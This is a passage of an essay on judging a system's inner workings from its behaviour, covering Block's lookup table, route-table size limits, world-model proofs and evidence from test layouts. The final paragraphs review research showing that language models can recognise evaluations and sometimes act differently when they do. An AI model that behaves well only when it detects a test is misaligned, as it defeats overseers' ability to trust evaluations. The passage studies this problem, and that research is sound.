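The machine gives sensible replies whatever anyone types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't learn how well that person plays chess from the games, even though the games are brilliant.

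The argument works because only finitely many different conversations can take place in an hour, so someone could in principle list them all. Block extends it to a robot whose senses have limited resolution, since only finitely many inputs are possible in a given time there too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the "agent function", which gives an action for each series of inputs, from the "agent program", which produces the actions. Different programs can compute the same function, and no test based only on which actions they take can tell them apart.

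However, nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he aims to refute a definition of intelligence. That is a good reply about definitions, but someone testing a real network wants to know which of the mechanisms that could fit inside it is there.

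Block also discusses a revised definition, on which an intelligent system must respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He answers that this definition is no longer purely behavioral, because it sets a condition on what happens inside. Any argument from a network's size also depends on more than behavior, although we can measure the size without understanding how the network works.

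### What a small network cannot be doing

Imagine a network that receives a map of flowers on a 10 by 10 grid and outputs an order for visiting them, starting from a nest that never moves. It might have a stored route for every possible layout. Six flowers can occupy the 100 squares in

$$\binom{100}{6} = 1{,}192{,}052{,}400$$

ways. There are 720 orders for visiting six flowers, and it takes log<sub>2</sub> 720, or about 9.5, bits to specify one of them. The same calculation for ten flowers gives a much larger table:

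| Flowers | Possible layouts | Bits per route | Size of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 9.5 | 1.4 gigabytes |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 21.8 | 47 terabytes |

The six-flower table would fit on a phone, but the ten-flower table would not fit in a network of 10 million numbers, which takes up 40 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. Even if the network stored only routes, it would have room for fewer than 15 million, or less than one layout in a million. If researchers tested it on 20 random layouts, the chance that it had stored a route for any of them would be about 1 in 60,000. So if it gives good routes for most of the 20, it is not looking them up in a table of exact layouts.

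The network might still come close to doing so by storing some typical layouts and using the route for whichever is most similar. This could work because moving one flower to the next square often leaves the best order unchanged. Researchers could test for this with pairs of layouts that differ by one square but have different best routes.

The calculation does not rule out a compact heuristic, since a short program for the convex-hull rule gives a route for all 17 trillion layouts. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that because a table is impractical in complex surroundings, an agent that succeeds there must contain something that predicts the results of its actions. That may be true when the goals and surroundings vary enough. But a rule for going around the outer edge can do well on many new layouts without predicting the length of any complete route.

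Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that some kinds of success do require such predictions. If an agent can follow instructions to reach a series of subgoals and does nearly as well as possible, its choices alone reveal roughly how likely each action is to lead to each result.

Their method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, suppose we want to know how often a robot on ice reaches the square it heads for. We could tell it to make 100 attempts and let it choose whether to aim for at most 60 successes or more than 60. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of 60, the point where its choice changes roughly indicates the success rate its behavior is suited to.

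Let P be the true probability, n the largest number of subgoals in a series that the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in our estimate is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the robot reaches the right square 75% of the time, and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 6.5 percentage points when n is 100 and within about 2 points when n is 1,000. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be inferred about an agent that is good only at goals for the next step.

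This result is impressive, but it does not show that the agent plans. The proof applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it works. A huge table like Block's, with a good action for every instruction, would also "contain" a world model in this sense, although it would never use the model to compare plans. The method requires an agent that accepts instructions, so it is better suited to language models than to bees.

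### How much evidence a test provides

Once tables are out of the question, researchers usually have to choose between a heuristic and a planner. Suppose that on certain layouts a heuristic has a 10% chance of giving the shortest route, and a planner that sometimes slips up has an 80% chance. If a network gives the shortest route on seven of ten new layouts, the result is

$$\frac{0.8^7 \times 0.2^3}{0.1^7 \times 0.9^3} \approx 23{,}000$$

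times as likely for the planner as for the heuristic. Even someone who had given the planner one chance in a thousand should now consider it about 96% likely, if these are the only two possibilities.

The choice of layouts makes an enormous difference. If the network really is the planner, this is roughly how many layouts it takes to favor the planner by 1,000 to 1:

| Heuristic's chance of giving the shortest route | Layouts needed |
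|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 40% | 21 |
| 70% | 270 |
| 80% | No number is enough |

In the last row, both explanations make the same prediction, so each result multiplies the odds by 1. Researchers had much the same problem with the bees in the pentagon, because two models of learning fit about equally well.

Suppose the convex-hull rule also has an 80% chance of giving the shortest route on each of the original layouts. The seven successes still count heavily against the first heuristic, but the planner and the hull rule are tied. For the same reason, the conflict layouts used on bees could count against the nearest-neighbor rule without showing that bees compare routes. Researchers can break the tie with layouts on which the hull rule fails, but the odds compare only explanations that somebody has proposed, and someone may later think of another rule that succeeds on those layouts as well.

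The calculation also treats each layout as separate evidence. If a network always gives the same answer for a given layout, ten trials on that layout provide no more evidence than one. Something similar is true of a monkey that has settled into a habit.

### Testing networks instead of animals

Amin and Singh note that observing an agent may take substantial resources, and for animals it usually does. At the rate the bumblebees foraged in the field pentagon, one bee would need more than nine days to complete 270 trials, and it would be learning the whole time. With a network, researchers can run 270 trials in parallel on identical copies, or reset one copy to its original state before each trial. They can therefore repeat the network's first encounter with a new layout as often as they like, which they can't do with an animal.

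But a thousand copies of a network count as one subject, so testing them shows only what that network does. To learn what a training method usually produces, researchers have to train several networks separately.

Researchers can also check whether a test layout was in the training data. Biologists rarely know an animal's history this well. The check is easy for a small network trained on computer-generated mazes. It is much harder for a language model, because a similar puzzle may appear in its training text in different words, and outside researchers often can't search that text.

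Response time is less useful as evidence with some networks than with animals. When monkeys take longer on harder problems, it suggests that they are comparing options. A network with a fixed number of layers takes about the same time on every problem, whether or not it searches. Response time can still provide a clue if the network can take extra steps or write out its reasoning before it answers.

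Another difficulty is that language models may recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and used questions to measure how well they could tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed-source models, the newest from each company did best.

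Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize tests when asked, and the models may be relying on superficial clues. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes that seem to detect a model's awareness of a test respond mostly to the standard format of test questions. This is a good reason not to assume that the model is thinking about being tested. But a model that behaves differently whenever it sees a certain format will mislead researchers just as badly as one that knows it is being tested.

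The evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites work in which adding remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removing them, had little or no effect on the models' answers. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias being measured in almost all of them.

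A model that always pursues the intended goal and one that pursues it only when it recognizes a test will behave the same way in every test they recognize, so running more of these tests won't help researchers tell them apart. Researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.
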